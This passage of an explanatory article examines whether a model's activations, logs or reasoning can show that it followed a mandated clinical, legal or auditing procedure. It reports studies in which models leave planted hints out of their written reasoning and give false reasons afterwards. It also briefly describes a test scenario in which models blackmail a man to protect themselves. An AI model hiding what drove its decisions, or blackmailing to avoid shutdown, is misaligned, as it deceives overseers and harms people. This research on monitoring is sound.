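# Verifying from a Model's Activations That It Followed a Mandated Procedure

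## What would be verified, and why is the written reasoning not enough?

A mandated procedure is a way of reaching a decision that a law, professional standard or guideline prescribes, as distinct from the decision itself. Examples include the procedures in clinical guidelines, the canons of statutory interpretation and the standards that govern auditors. When a person does the work, a supervisor checks compliance by reading the file and, in doubtful cases, by asking the person. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do work of this kind, and most current models write out a series of steps before they answer. Researchers have spent several years testing whether this text, called the chain of thought or written reasoning, is a record that a supervisor could use in the same way. Because the results are mixed, some researchers now train small classifiers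 to infer how a model reached its answer from the numbers it computes while it works.

### Three claims and three examples

A statement that a model "followed the guideline" can make one of three claims. The outcome claim is only that the model's answer is one the procedure permits. The recital claim is that its written reasoning names the right steps and arrives at the answer. The production claim is that the steps produced the answer, so a different result at one of them could have changed the decision.

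One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. A lucky guess satisfies only the outcome claim. A model that settles on an answer for some other reason and then writes up textbook steps satisfies the outcome and recital claims, and a reader of the file will see nothing wrong. A deviation is a case in which the production claim is false because the model reached its answer without following the mandated procedure, though the answer may still be correct. Whether a legal duty to give reasons extends to the production claim differs from field to field.

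Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, raises the risk of stroke. Anticoagulant drugs lower that risk but increase bleeding. Clinicians following stroke-risk guidelines add up points for listed risk factors and recommend the drug once the total reaches a threshold. In a simplified version, age 75 or over counts for two points, high blood pressure, diabetes and heart failure count for one each, and the threshold for treatment is two. A 78-year-old with diabetes scores three and should be treated under this guideline. A model could recommend the drug because it added up the points, or because the referral letter mentions that a cardiologist already favours it, and the written reasoning could show the same sum either way. A model that relied on the cardiologist's opinion could also recommend the drug for a 60-year-old with none of the listed factors if the same cardiologist favoured it.

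The legal example is a rule that the philosopher H. L. A. Hart made famous in 1958: no vehicles in the park. An ambulance drives in to collect an injured visitor. An interpreter who goes by the text asks whether an ambulance is a vehicle in ordinary usage, finds that it is, and applies the ban. One who goes by purpose asks what the ban is for, presumably the quiet and safety of people in the park, and lets the ambulance through. Suppose the jurisdiction tells interpreters to start with the text and turn to purpose only if the text is unclear. A model that leans towards admitting the ambulance and then discovers that "vehicle" is ambiguous has recited the canon without using it. (Critics say the same of human judges.)

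The third example comes from auditing. An auditor can test a company's payroll figure by multiplying the number of employees by their fixed rates of pay and comparing the result with the ledger. This example appears in the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 520* (2009), the British and Irish edition of the international standard on analytical procedures. Paragraph 5 requires the auditor to develop an expectation of the recorded amount, judge whether that expectation is precise enough to reveal a material misstatement, and decide how large a difference is acceptable without further investigation. A later New Zealand edition, the XRB's *ISA (NZ) 520*, keeps the requirement to develop an expectation.

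Textbooks add that the auditor should form the expectation before looking at the recorded figure, since an estimate made with the ledger open tends to land near the ledger's figure. Paragraph 5 of ISA 520 implies only that the expectation comes before the comparison. The American audit regulator has proposed something closer to the textbook rule. The PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, a draft of June 2024, would forbid auditors to build the expectation from the company's own amount or from information based on it, a practice the regulator calls circular auditing. The international standard is also under revision, and the board that writes it released a draft in August (IAASB, 2026). The summary in the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an Australian consultation paper, describes a requirement for a sufficiently precise expectation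 and a cap on the acceptable difference, and mentions no ban on circularity. Building the expectation from independent data before making the comparison is therefore good practice and a proposed American rule, but the text of ISA 520 does not require it.

### What there is to read inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the network keeps a vector, a list of what is typically several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

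vector after the layer = vector before the layer + what the layer computed

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total that every later layer can use. Engineers call it the residual stream. Attention, one part of each layer, brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at the word "treat" can contain information about the age given in the referral letter a page earlier. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The model produces its written reasoning this way, and then its answer. The numbers it computes along the way, including the residual stream, are its activations.

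Nothing in this design forces the answer to depend on the written reasoning. When the model produces its answer, it can attend to both the reasoning and the original prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes for information, one from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer and one directly from the prompt to the answer. Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Because the direct route is open, the reasoning can correlate with the answer without helping to cause it.

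A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the case or of the reasoning from the model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. To build one for the stroke guideline, a researcher would collect cases in which the model added up the points and cases in which it deferred to the cardiologist, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and adjust the weights until the deviations scored high and the compliant cases low. The hard part is knowing which cases are which. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, researchers use an intervention, in which they deliberately change the activations and see whether the answer changes as their hypothesis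 predicts.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two deviations score 0.9 and 0.4, and two compliant cases score 0.6 and 0.2. The deviation scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a deviation with a compliant case, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC doesn't show where to set the threshold for raising an alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, this probe would catch one deviation, miss the other, and wrongly flag one of the two compliant cases, a false-positive rate of 50%.

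### Planting a hint

Researchers test whether written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer by planting an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023 and found that models seldom mentioned the planted feature even when it changed the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, whose training rewards long written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

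Those two widely circulated numbers are based on two models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights from nine developers. It used 300 questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. Excluding one hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the planted option in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

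The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted it. Newer models did better than older ones from the same family in the two comparisons available, which is mildly encouraging, but even the best model left the hint out about one time in ten.

How often models acknowledged the hint depended a good deal on the kind of hint. They acknowledged it most often when it came from a stolen answer key or a leaked grading scheme, and least often when it was an expert's opinion or the model's own supposed earlier answer. This is awkward for regulated work, because case files are full of expert opinions and earlier answers, such as the cardiologist's view in the referral letter or last year's audit working papers.

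Which text the reviewer reads also matters, because many models produce a long private draft and then a shorter visible answer. By a rough keyword count, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the drafts and 28.6% of the visible answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) made the same comparison for 10,506 shifted answers. In 55.4%, the draft mentioned the hint and the visible answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5%. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it. A hospital or an audit firm that archives only the visible answer would lose most of these disclosures.

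How firm are these percentages? Not very. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 cases with three different classifiers. Simple keyword matching put disclosure at 74.4%. A pipeline that tried keywords first and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three language models gave 82.6%, and the single Claude judge gave the 69.7% above. The gap is widest where it hurts most:

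| Hint in the prompt | Shifted answers | Disclosed, by the pipeline | Disclosed, by the single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata tags give it as the key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone got the key by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

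With the professor hint, the pipeline counted 883 cases as disclosure that the judge did not, while the judge counted only two that the pipeline did not. The keyword stage accepts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge requires the reasoning to rely on the professor's view to reach the answer. This is nearly the difference between the recital claim and the production claim, and it changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is first by the pipeline and seventh by the judge. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate is 39%, 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the study and the classifier, though Young's hints were also blunter than those of Chen and colleagues, so the three figures do not measure quite the same thing. No single rate should be quoted as a property of a model, but omission is common enough to matter under every classifier.

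Asking the model afterwards does not make up for unreliable written reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted a hint in the model's private draft, and the model continued from it as if from its own text. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence giving a reason to avoid Einstein. Einstein and the equivalent items in 49 other lists had appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers. After the insertion they appeared in 7% to 44%, depending on the model and the wording. So the draft steers the answer, at least when it contains an instruction this direct. But when the researchers asked why Einstein was missing, the models gave the planted reason in only 1.0% to 17.9% of cases where it was outrageous (hatred of humans) and 14.2% to 70.9% where it was plausible.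 Usually they gave some other respectable reason. These rates may be a little low, because the reported totals seem to include follow-up questions about lists that had kept the item. That could explain part of DeepSeek-R1's failure to report the planted reason, but it is unlikely to explain Qwen3-8B's 1.0%.

### Does an omission prove the reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete and still describe, as far as it goes, what produced the answer. A network spreads its computation over many layers and thousands of numbers, so any account of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. They first reproduced the earlier negative finding on three small models and three sets of questions, where the hint test marked the reasoning as unfaithful in at least 80% of the cases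 where the hint changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the reasoning that had been marked unfaithful.

One test replaces the whole written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the text had affected it. More than 20% of the texts passed this test in many settings, and up to 60% did in one. A second test retrains the model to forget a single reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. For one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts this test could assess contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

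They also sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint and the model Gemma-3-4B, that chance approached 0.9 at 16 attempts. They took this as a sign that the hint had been part of the reasoning all along and would be mentioned if there were room. This is the weakest part of the case, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in one run out of ten would already reach about 0.81 at 16 attempts. With hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, the chance barely rose on the small models, however many attempts they made. The estimate also relies on repeated attempts, while a clinic files only one piece of written reasoning per patient.

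The mediation analysis is stronger. It splits the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer into two parts:

- direct effect: add the hint to the question, but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it;
- indirect effect: leave the hint out of the question, but insert the reasoning the model wrote under its influence.

Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for every small model and every set of questions, so the hint worked partly through the text without appearing in it. The direct effect, which bypasses the text, was often about as large, and with the metadata hint it was generally the larger of the two. Results for larger models were more mixed, and some indirect effects were negative. The language model they used to detect mentions of the hint was poor, with 36% precision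 and 31% recall, so most of the mentions it reported were false and it missed most of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on texts with no hint words, and report that the conclusions held.

A model's failure to mention a hint does not show that the rest of its written reasoning is a sham, but the omission can still hide a deviation from a mandated procedure. The guideline has a closed list of risk factors, and the cardiologist's opinion is not on it. If that opinion changed the recommendation, the model deviated, whether we call its written reasoning unfaithful or merely incomplete. An unmentioned influence that works through the written reasoning is arguably worse for a reviewer than one that bypasses it, because every written step may be one the model really used and the recommendation may still be skewed.

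In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show how that bending happens. They took 40 questions on which a professor hint worked, and for each chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its first sentence under the same question without the hint and let the model finish 100 times. Then they repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible. They call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint biases many small choices about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait", which often marks a model doubling back, appeared 30% less often under a hint. In the park example, such a nudge might affect which dictionary senses of "vehicle" come up, even if each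 sentence about them is sound.

Macar and colleagues found something similar without planting an answer. They had a model screen eight résumés for an IT job, each under four names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. Models almost never mention such attributes in their reasoning, but the name still shifted which remarks the model made about the candidate. Some of those remarks, such as calling the person overqualified, pushed the decision towards no.

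In all of these experiments, the researcher knows what to vary, adding the professor or swapping the name and then looking for the effect. A reviewer with a finished case file has a referral letter of several pages and no idea which line, if any, influenced the decision. Activations may help, because they can contain traces of a hint that the written reasoning never mentions. Zaman and Srivastava looked for such traces with the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into word probabilities as though the network had stopped there. In reasoning that never used words such as "Stanford" or "professor", they found positions where hint-related words ranked among the five most probable at some layer. In Llama-3.2-3B the signal peaked between layers 20 and 25, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. They selected positions where such words surfaced, so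 the result shows that traces exist but not how common they are. They also knew which words to look for. Other researchers have used hint experiments as training data to test directly whether a probe can detect such traces reliably enough to expose a deviation.

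## How much can be checked without looking inside the model?

Ordinary software can check a good part of a mandated procedure without access to activations, though how much depends on what each requirement covers. Some requirements prescribe visible acts, such as ordering a kidney test before prescribing a drug, consulting the current edition of a guideline or escalating a case to a senior colleague. Others are information barriers, which keep something from the decision-maker until a certain point, as the auditing textbooks' rule about the ledger does. The rest prescribe steps of reasoning, such as adding up the risk points or starting from the ordinary meaning of "vehicle". Many procedures mix all three kinds, so anyone designing a check has to sort the requirements clause by clause.

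### Visible acts

A model that works as an agent acts by calling tools. It sends a request to a search engine, a patient database or an ordering system, and the surrounding software returns a result and can log the exchange. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, turn a procedure into constraints that a program can test against such a log. They use a form of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about order in time, with operators for "always" and "eventually". The rule that a citation must follow every search becomes:

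always (search → eventually cite)

The program goes through the log, finds which constraints the agent violated, and computes a score:

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated constraints ÷ weight of all constraints)

Suppose a hospital sets three constraints for the stroke guideline: look up the patient's age (weight 1), look up the medical history (weight 1), and run the risk calculator before opening the prescribing tool (weight 2). A model that does both lookups but opens the prescribing tool before running the calculator gets 2 of 4 points, a score of 0.5. The designer chooses the weights, so a score of 0.9 means little to someone who hasn't seen them.

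A monitor can check the same constraints during the run and block a call that would break a "not before" rule. This cannot work for "eventually" rules, because the missing step may still come at any point before the run ends.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial arithmetic procedures that took between 2 and 50 tool calls. The models often answered correctly despite doing steps out of order. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 94.4% of the time but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its steps. Blocking a bad call with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models, in one case from 0.596 to 0.867. Under a stricter setting, which ended the run after repeated violations, three models did worse than with no enforcement. In a hospital, stopping a procedure halfway could also cause harm.

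In debt collection, for example, Thai law forbids a collector to reveal the debt to anyone unconnected with it, so callers must confirm who they are speaking to before stating the amount owed. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, wrote each creditor's procedure as a single machine-readable file called FlowSpec. One entry locks the account-lookup tool until the person has confirmed their name. The agent picks every sentence from a catalogue that the creditor has approved, so it cannot make a threat that isn't in the catalogue.

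They trained a small model, with 9 billion parameters, on 2,506 generated conversations and tested it on 43 scripted scenarios from four procedures that were not in the training data. It passed 15 scenarios before training and 40 after. Most of the improvement was in following the file, such as calling the required tool or recording the right outcome. The pass rate on these checks rose from about 70% to between 93% and 100%. The model handled what the caller said almost perfectly even before training. A model three times the size passed 37 scenarios without this training, so the training mainly made up for the small size that the client's hardware required.

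A pass here means that the log matched the file, and Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues say that conformance to FlowSpec is not legal compliance. In the largest of the four procedures, software could test only 8 of the 35 constraints. The other 27 were prose instructions that the model might not follow. When the researchers audited their files, they found 11 defects. The test scores could not reveal three of these, because the same faulty file had produced both the training data and the tests. One of the three recorded a silent line as a successful call. The tests did expose another defect, which had revealed the balance to an unverified person in about 1% of the generated conversations.

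A log can record that a model opened the guideline, but even a perfect log can't show that the model used it. Elkoussy and Perez partly address this problem with a grounding constraint, which requires every name and number in the answer to appear in some tool result. They gave models tools to search 16 collections of Python code and asked where particular functions were defined. Under an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly about half the time, and none of those correct answers met the constraint. The models were probably answering from memory, because accuracy fell from 52% on popular code to 24% on obscure code. But a model could meet the constraint without using the guideline to decide, by opening it, deciding on other grounds and quoting a line from it. A refusal also passes automatically, because it contains nothing to verify.

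### Information barriers

For the payroll test, a system designer can guarantee that the model follows the textbook rule. The model receives the headcount and pay rates, but the tool that returns the recorded payroll figure stays locked until the model has saved its expectation. The system timestamps the expectation and accepts no revisions. The recorded figure cannot influence the expectation because the model receives it only afterward.

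There is good reason to do this with human auditors too. *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013) reports an experiment in which auditors who knew the client's unaudited balance favoured explanations and evidence suggesting that the balance was reasonable. The current American standard, PCAOB *AS 2305*, requires the auditor to document the expectation if comparing it with the ledger is the main test of a significant item. The documentation rule does not cover when the auditor formed the expectation, so the working papers can look complete even if the ledger was open throughout. A tool that keeps the ledger locked until the auditor records an expectation provides evidence of the order.

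The barrier, like the PCAOB's proposed ban on circular auditing, has to cover more than the one figure. A staff list with the payroll total at the bottom could reveal that figure, and so could a budget that management revised after year end. The designer would have to trace the source of each input and clear any memory the model keeps between sessions. This is tedious but ordinary data work, and it gives more certainty than any probe could.

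However, the barrier proves only that the model's saved answer did not depend on the withheld information, such as the ledger. That answer could still be a round guess. Some information also cannot be withheld. A hospital could remove the cardiologist's opinion from the referral letter until the model has counted the points, but nobody can hide the purpose of the park rule from a model that learned in training why parks ban vehicles.

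### Changing one fact at a time

When the requirement applies to the reasoning itself, a tester can change one fact in a case, run the model again and infer its method from how the answer changes. Under the simplified stroke guideline, the 78-year-old with diabetes scores three points. Without diabetes, she would score two and should still get the drug. If she had diabetes but were 70, she would score one and should not get it. A model that defers to the cardiologist would recommend the drug in all three cases, so only changing her age distinguishes it from a model that counts points.

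Checking from the outside is easiest when the procedure can be written as a program. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) converted recommendations from American clinical guidelines into 2,793 small programs, used them to generate training cases, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on those cases. They then tested the model on 100 cases from guidelines outside the training data. Each case had two edited versions, one that should leave the recommendation unchanged and one that should change it. The model received the guideline passage and all the patient's details. It chose the right action in 74 of the original cases and in 61 of the versions that should change the recommendation, but it got both right for only 51 cases.

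Shen and colleagues also had two language models judge whether the written reasoning identified the decisive facts and applied the right rule. Across all 300 versions, the model recommended the correct action 68.3% of the time, but the two judges rated only 58.9% and 60.1% of its answers as reaching that action through sound written reasoning. Roughly one in eight correct recommendations therefore came with the wrong facts or the wrong rule. A language model also supplied the reference answers, so these figures are less reliable than they look.

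In law there is usually no program to supply the right answer, but the same design can still show which factors count. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 American federal judges an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A military commander had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction and half received one that supported reversal. The commander was either remorseful and active in reconciliation work or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, which had no bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with summaries in place of the two longest documents. They ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. These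 are the shares of decisions that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences and regression results they report:

| Precedent supports | Defendant | GPT-4o | Federal judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% |

The precedent made a statistically significant difference to GPT-4o and the defendant's character did not. With the judges it was the other way round. The result for the judges is shakier, because there were only about eight of them per version and nearly all the effect of sympathy comes from the first row. "Follows precedent" also needs a pinch of salt. GPT-4o still upheld the conviction in 76% of the runs where the precedent pointed to reversal. (It was entitled to, since the precedent was persuasive and not binding.)

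Comparing decisions across cases exposed the influence of sympathy, which a reader of the written explanations would have missed. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations and the judges did so in 61% of theirs, but nobody mentioned sympathy, including the judges it seems to have swayed.

However, the inference does not generalize well across prompts, models or settings. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision in the role of a legal scholar, it became more likely to endorse the conviction of the *sympathetic* defendant, the opposite of the judges' leaning, and its explanations again left this out. Among newer models, Gemini 3 Pro responded only to precedent, while Llama 4 Scout responded to both factors. GPT-4.1 went against precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another. Posner and Saran suggest that the models working from summaries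 may have missed subtle cues about character. This fits poorly with their own description, which places those cues in the statement of facts and the briefs, both of which GPT-4o received in full. A tester would have to repeat the experiment for each model, prompt and setting in use, and would learn only about the factors they varied.

### Resampling the written reasoning

A tester can also keep the case the same and vary the model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues did this to test whether a reason that a model states affects what it does. They cut the reasoning just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and kept the runs in which the new sentence meant something different. If the decisions in those runs are similar to the decisions made with the original sentence in place, the original sentence had little effect.

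A model often brings the deleted idea back a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again each time it returned, counted how many attempts it took to keep the idea out, and measured the effect only in runs where it was gone completely.

They applied this to a test scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. The reasoning contains sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader would take for the motive. Across four models, those sentences disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them, and the decisions hardly changed without them. Sentences that laid out a plan had larger effects. In regulated work, the same test could be applied to the sentence that adds up the patient's points. If the model recommends the drug just as often when the sum never appears, the sum probably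 didn't affect the recommendation.

Writing the replacement sentence by hand is quicker but less reliable. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the models' behavior mostly stayed the same. Similar sentences that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. A tester who used only handwritten edits could wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't affect the model's behavior.

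Resampling takes hundreds of runs per document and needs a model that will continue from an edited draft. It also measures only effects that pass through the written text. The prompt can still affect the answer directly, so a sentence may show no effect either because the model never needed it or because the same consideration influenced the answer without being written down.

### Classifying the argument on the page

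An easier approach is to have a second model read the reasoning and label the method. In law, the canons of interpretation are natural labels. German courts traditionally use four: the wording of the provision (grammatical), its place among other provisions (systematic), the legislature's intention (historical) and its objective purpose (teleological). Ringe (2026), in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, annotated 28 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court and tested four language models on seven yes-or-no questions. Some were about whether a sentence supports a given reading of a statute, and others were about which canon it uses.

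Ringe scored the models by F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that were flagged correctly with the share of sentences that should have been flagged and were. A perfect score is 100. Averages over the seven questions ranged from 70.4 to 79.2. The models were best at recognising grammatical arguments, with a mean of 82.9, and worst at systematic ones, with a mean of 58.4. They tended to rely on surface cues, applying the grammatical label when the German word for "wording" appeared and the systematic label when any other provision was cited. Only one person annotated the decisions, so we don't know how often two lawyers would agree on the labels.

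Better models will presumably raise these scores, but the main difficulty is that the annotations can record only the considerations a court wrote down, which may not be the ones that led to its decision. Ringe starts from the jurist Karl Larenz's definition of interpreting as choosing a reading on the basis of considerations, and takes this to require that the considerations cause the choice. If an interpreter admits the ambulance because of the rule's purpose but cites only the textual canon, a perfect classifier would still label the opinion grammatical, which would be a correct description of the opinion. In the war crimes experiment, it would have found only conventional legal argument in the judges' explanations. Detectors that search written reasoning for signs of unfaithfulness have the same limit because they also use only the text.

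### One patient, two routes

In the earlier example of the 78-year-old with diabetes, the referral letter says that the cardiologist favours the drug, and the model recommends it. The log records that the model opened both the letter and the guideline, and the written reasoning shows the model adding two points and one point to get three. Nobody removed the cardiologist's opinion from the letter beforehand.

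A tester now deletes the cardiologist's opinion and runs the case again. The model still recommends the drug, but a model that deferred to the opinion in the original run would do the same if it falls back on the points when there is no opinion. So the tester restores the opinion and removes the risk factors instead. Suppose the model then recommends the drug in 30 out of 100 runs. This is worrying, because it means the model sometimes defers to the cardiologist when the patient should not be treated under the guideline. More reruns would give a better estimate of how often the model defers, but no number of them would settle whether it deferred in the original run, where counting the points and deferring lead to the same recommendation.

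Apart from the text, that run differs from the others in its activations. To use them, an examiner first has to specify what counting the points would look like inside a network.

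## What would count as having followed a procedure inside the network?

A network has followed a procedure if each prescribed step has a counterpart in its activations that serves the same function. For the stroke guideline, some part of the activations would have to vary with the patient's total score, and changing that part would have to change the recommendation just as a different score would. The effect on the recommendation is harder to establish, because a probe could find the score even in a network that doesn't use it.

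### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

Philosophers have argued about the same gap in people. In 1970 W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that the rule guides. He pointed out that two different grammars can generate the same sentences, so a speaker's sentences fit both. Quine counted a rule as guiding only if the speaker could state it, which is a poor test for language models, since they can state almost any rule. Gareth Evans proposed a better test in 1981. He described a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred simple sentences. One speaker has memorised a hundred separate meanings, while another works out each meaning from its two parts. They agree on every sentence, but if an injury wipes out one name, the speaker who works from parts loses ten sentences at once. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein sets out a more pessimistic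 argument, that no fact about a person's behaviour or inner states settles whether they mean addition by "plus" or some odd rule that matches addition on every sum they have done so far. The tests that researchers run on networks are closer to Evans's, since they examine which parts depend on which and don't try to settle meaning.

### Swapping a step between two runs

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple procedure correctly describes how a more complicated system works. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to neural networks. The tester first writes the procedure as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from those before it. In the stroke guideline, the patient's details are the inputs, the total score is an intermediate variable, and the recommendation is the output.

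The tester then matches each variable to a part of the network and leaves the rest of the network unmatched. The part can be a group of neurons, but information may also be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore searches for a rotation of the activation vector that makes a few of the new coordinates behave like the variable.

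The tester then performs a swap, or interchange intervention. The tester runs the network on one case, the source, and records the values in the matched part. While running the network on another case, the base, the tester overwrites that part with the recorded values. The tester also works through the base case on paper using the prescribed procedure, but gives the variable matched to that part its value from the source case. The swap succeeds if the network's answer matches the one worked out on paper.

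Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps that succeed:

IIA = (1 ÷ |D|) × Σ 1[ N(b, part ← s) = P(b, variable ← s) ]

The sum runs over D, the set of pairs of a base case b and a source case s. N(b, part ← s) is the network's answer on b when the matched part takes the value it had on s, and P(b, variable ← s) is the procedure's answer after the same swap. The bracket is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. When b and s are the same case, the swap changes nothing, so the pair only tests whether the network's ordinary answer is right.

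A network can answer every input correctly and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that answers a logic task correctly on all four possible inputs. The procedure has two intermediate variables, and the inputs form 16 ordered pairs, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network and the procedure disagree after six of them, so the IIA is 26 ÷ 32, or 81.25%.

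The method also works on language models, at least for simple tasks. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, on the task of deciding whether a price falls within a given range. A procedure with two yes-or-no variables, one for each end of the range, matched the model well. A guideline with a treatment threshold has a similar form.

### Two stroke scores that always agree

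Two editions of the European guideline on atrial fibrillation use different procedures but give every patient the same recommendation, so the recommendations can't show which procedure was followed. Both give one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, vascular disease and an age of 65 to 74, and two points each for an age of 75 or over and for an earlier stroke or clot. The 2020 edition, from the European Society of Cardiology (ESC), adds a point for female sex. It recommends an anticoagulant at a score of 2 for men and 3 for women, and advises doctors to consider one at 1 for men and 2 for women. ESC (2024) drops the point for sex and uses the men's thresholds for everybody.

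The two changes cancel out. Let n be the newer score, and let f be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The older score is n + f, and the older threshold for recommending treatment is 2 + f:

n + f ≥ 2 + f, which is the same as n ≥ 2

The threshold for considering treatment works the same way, so a patient with the same risk factors gets the same advice from either score. The ESC's 2024 text makes this point itself. Because earlier guidelines set different levels for women and men, a score without sex had "effectively been in place" already. (The editions do differ on a few patients for other reasons. The newer one recommends anticoagulants for everyone who has atrial fibrillation together with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy or cardiac amyloidosis, two diseases of the heart muscle, whatever their score.)

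A tester who changes one fact about the patient and runs the model again will therefore never find out which score it uses, but a swap can reveal it. A 68-year-old woman with no other risk factor has an older score of 2, one point for age and one for sex, and a newer score of 1. Under both procedures, the doctor should consider treatment. A 50-year-old man with no risk factors scores 0 on both, and the doctor would not offer him the drug under either procedure.

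Now the tester transplants the woman's internal score into the run on the man, leaving his sex as it was. By the older procedure the network has a man with a score of 2, so it should recommend treatment. By the newer one it has a patient with a score of 1, so it should only suggest considering it. Other pairs of patients give other predictions (none of them has any risk factor apart from age):

| Score taken from | Put into the run on | Older procedure predicts | Newer procedure predicts |
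|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 68 | Man, 50 | Recommend | Consider |
| Woman, 50 | Man, 50 | Consider | No treatment |
| Man, 68 | Woman, 68 | No treatment | Consider |
| Man, 68 | Man, 50 | Consider | Consider |

The last row shows that some swaps cannot separate the two procedures, and including them can make a wrong hypothesis look well supported. Suppose the tester uses six patients, a man and a woman at each of the ages 50, 68 and 76, and tries all 36 combinations of source and base. If the network uses the newer procedure, the older one will still predict its answer correctly 24 times. It gets all 18 swaps within a sex right, and 6 of the 18 between the sexes, where the score is so high or so low that one point makes no difference. The wrong procedure would therefore have an IIA of 67%. A tester who wants to separate two procedures should choose swaps on which they disagree and report those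 results separately.

Which score a model uses usually doesn't matter to the patient if the advice is the same. But the older procedure can't produce a score for someone whose record gives no sex, and the ESC gives the omission of non-binary and transgender people as one reason for the change. A hospital that has adopted the 2024 edition would want to know whether its model still adds the point for female sex.

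### One run with two sufficient reasons

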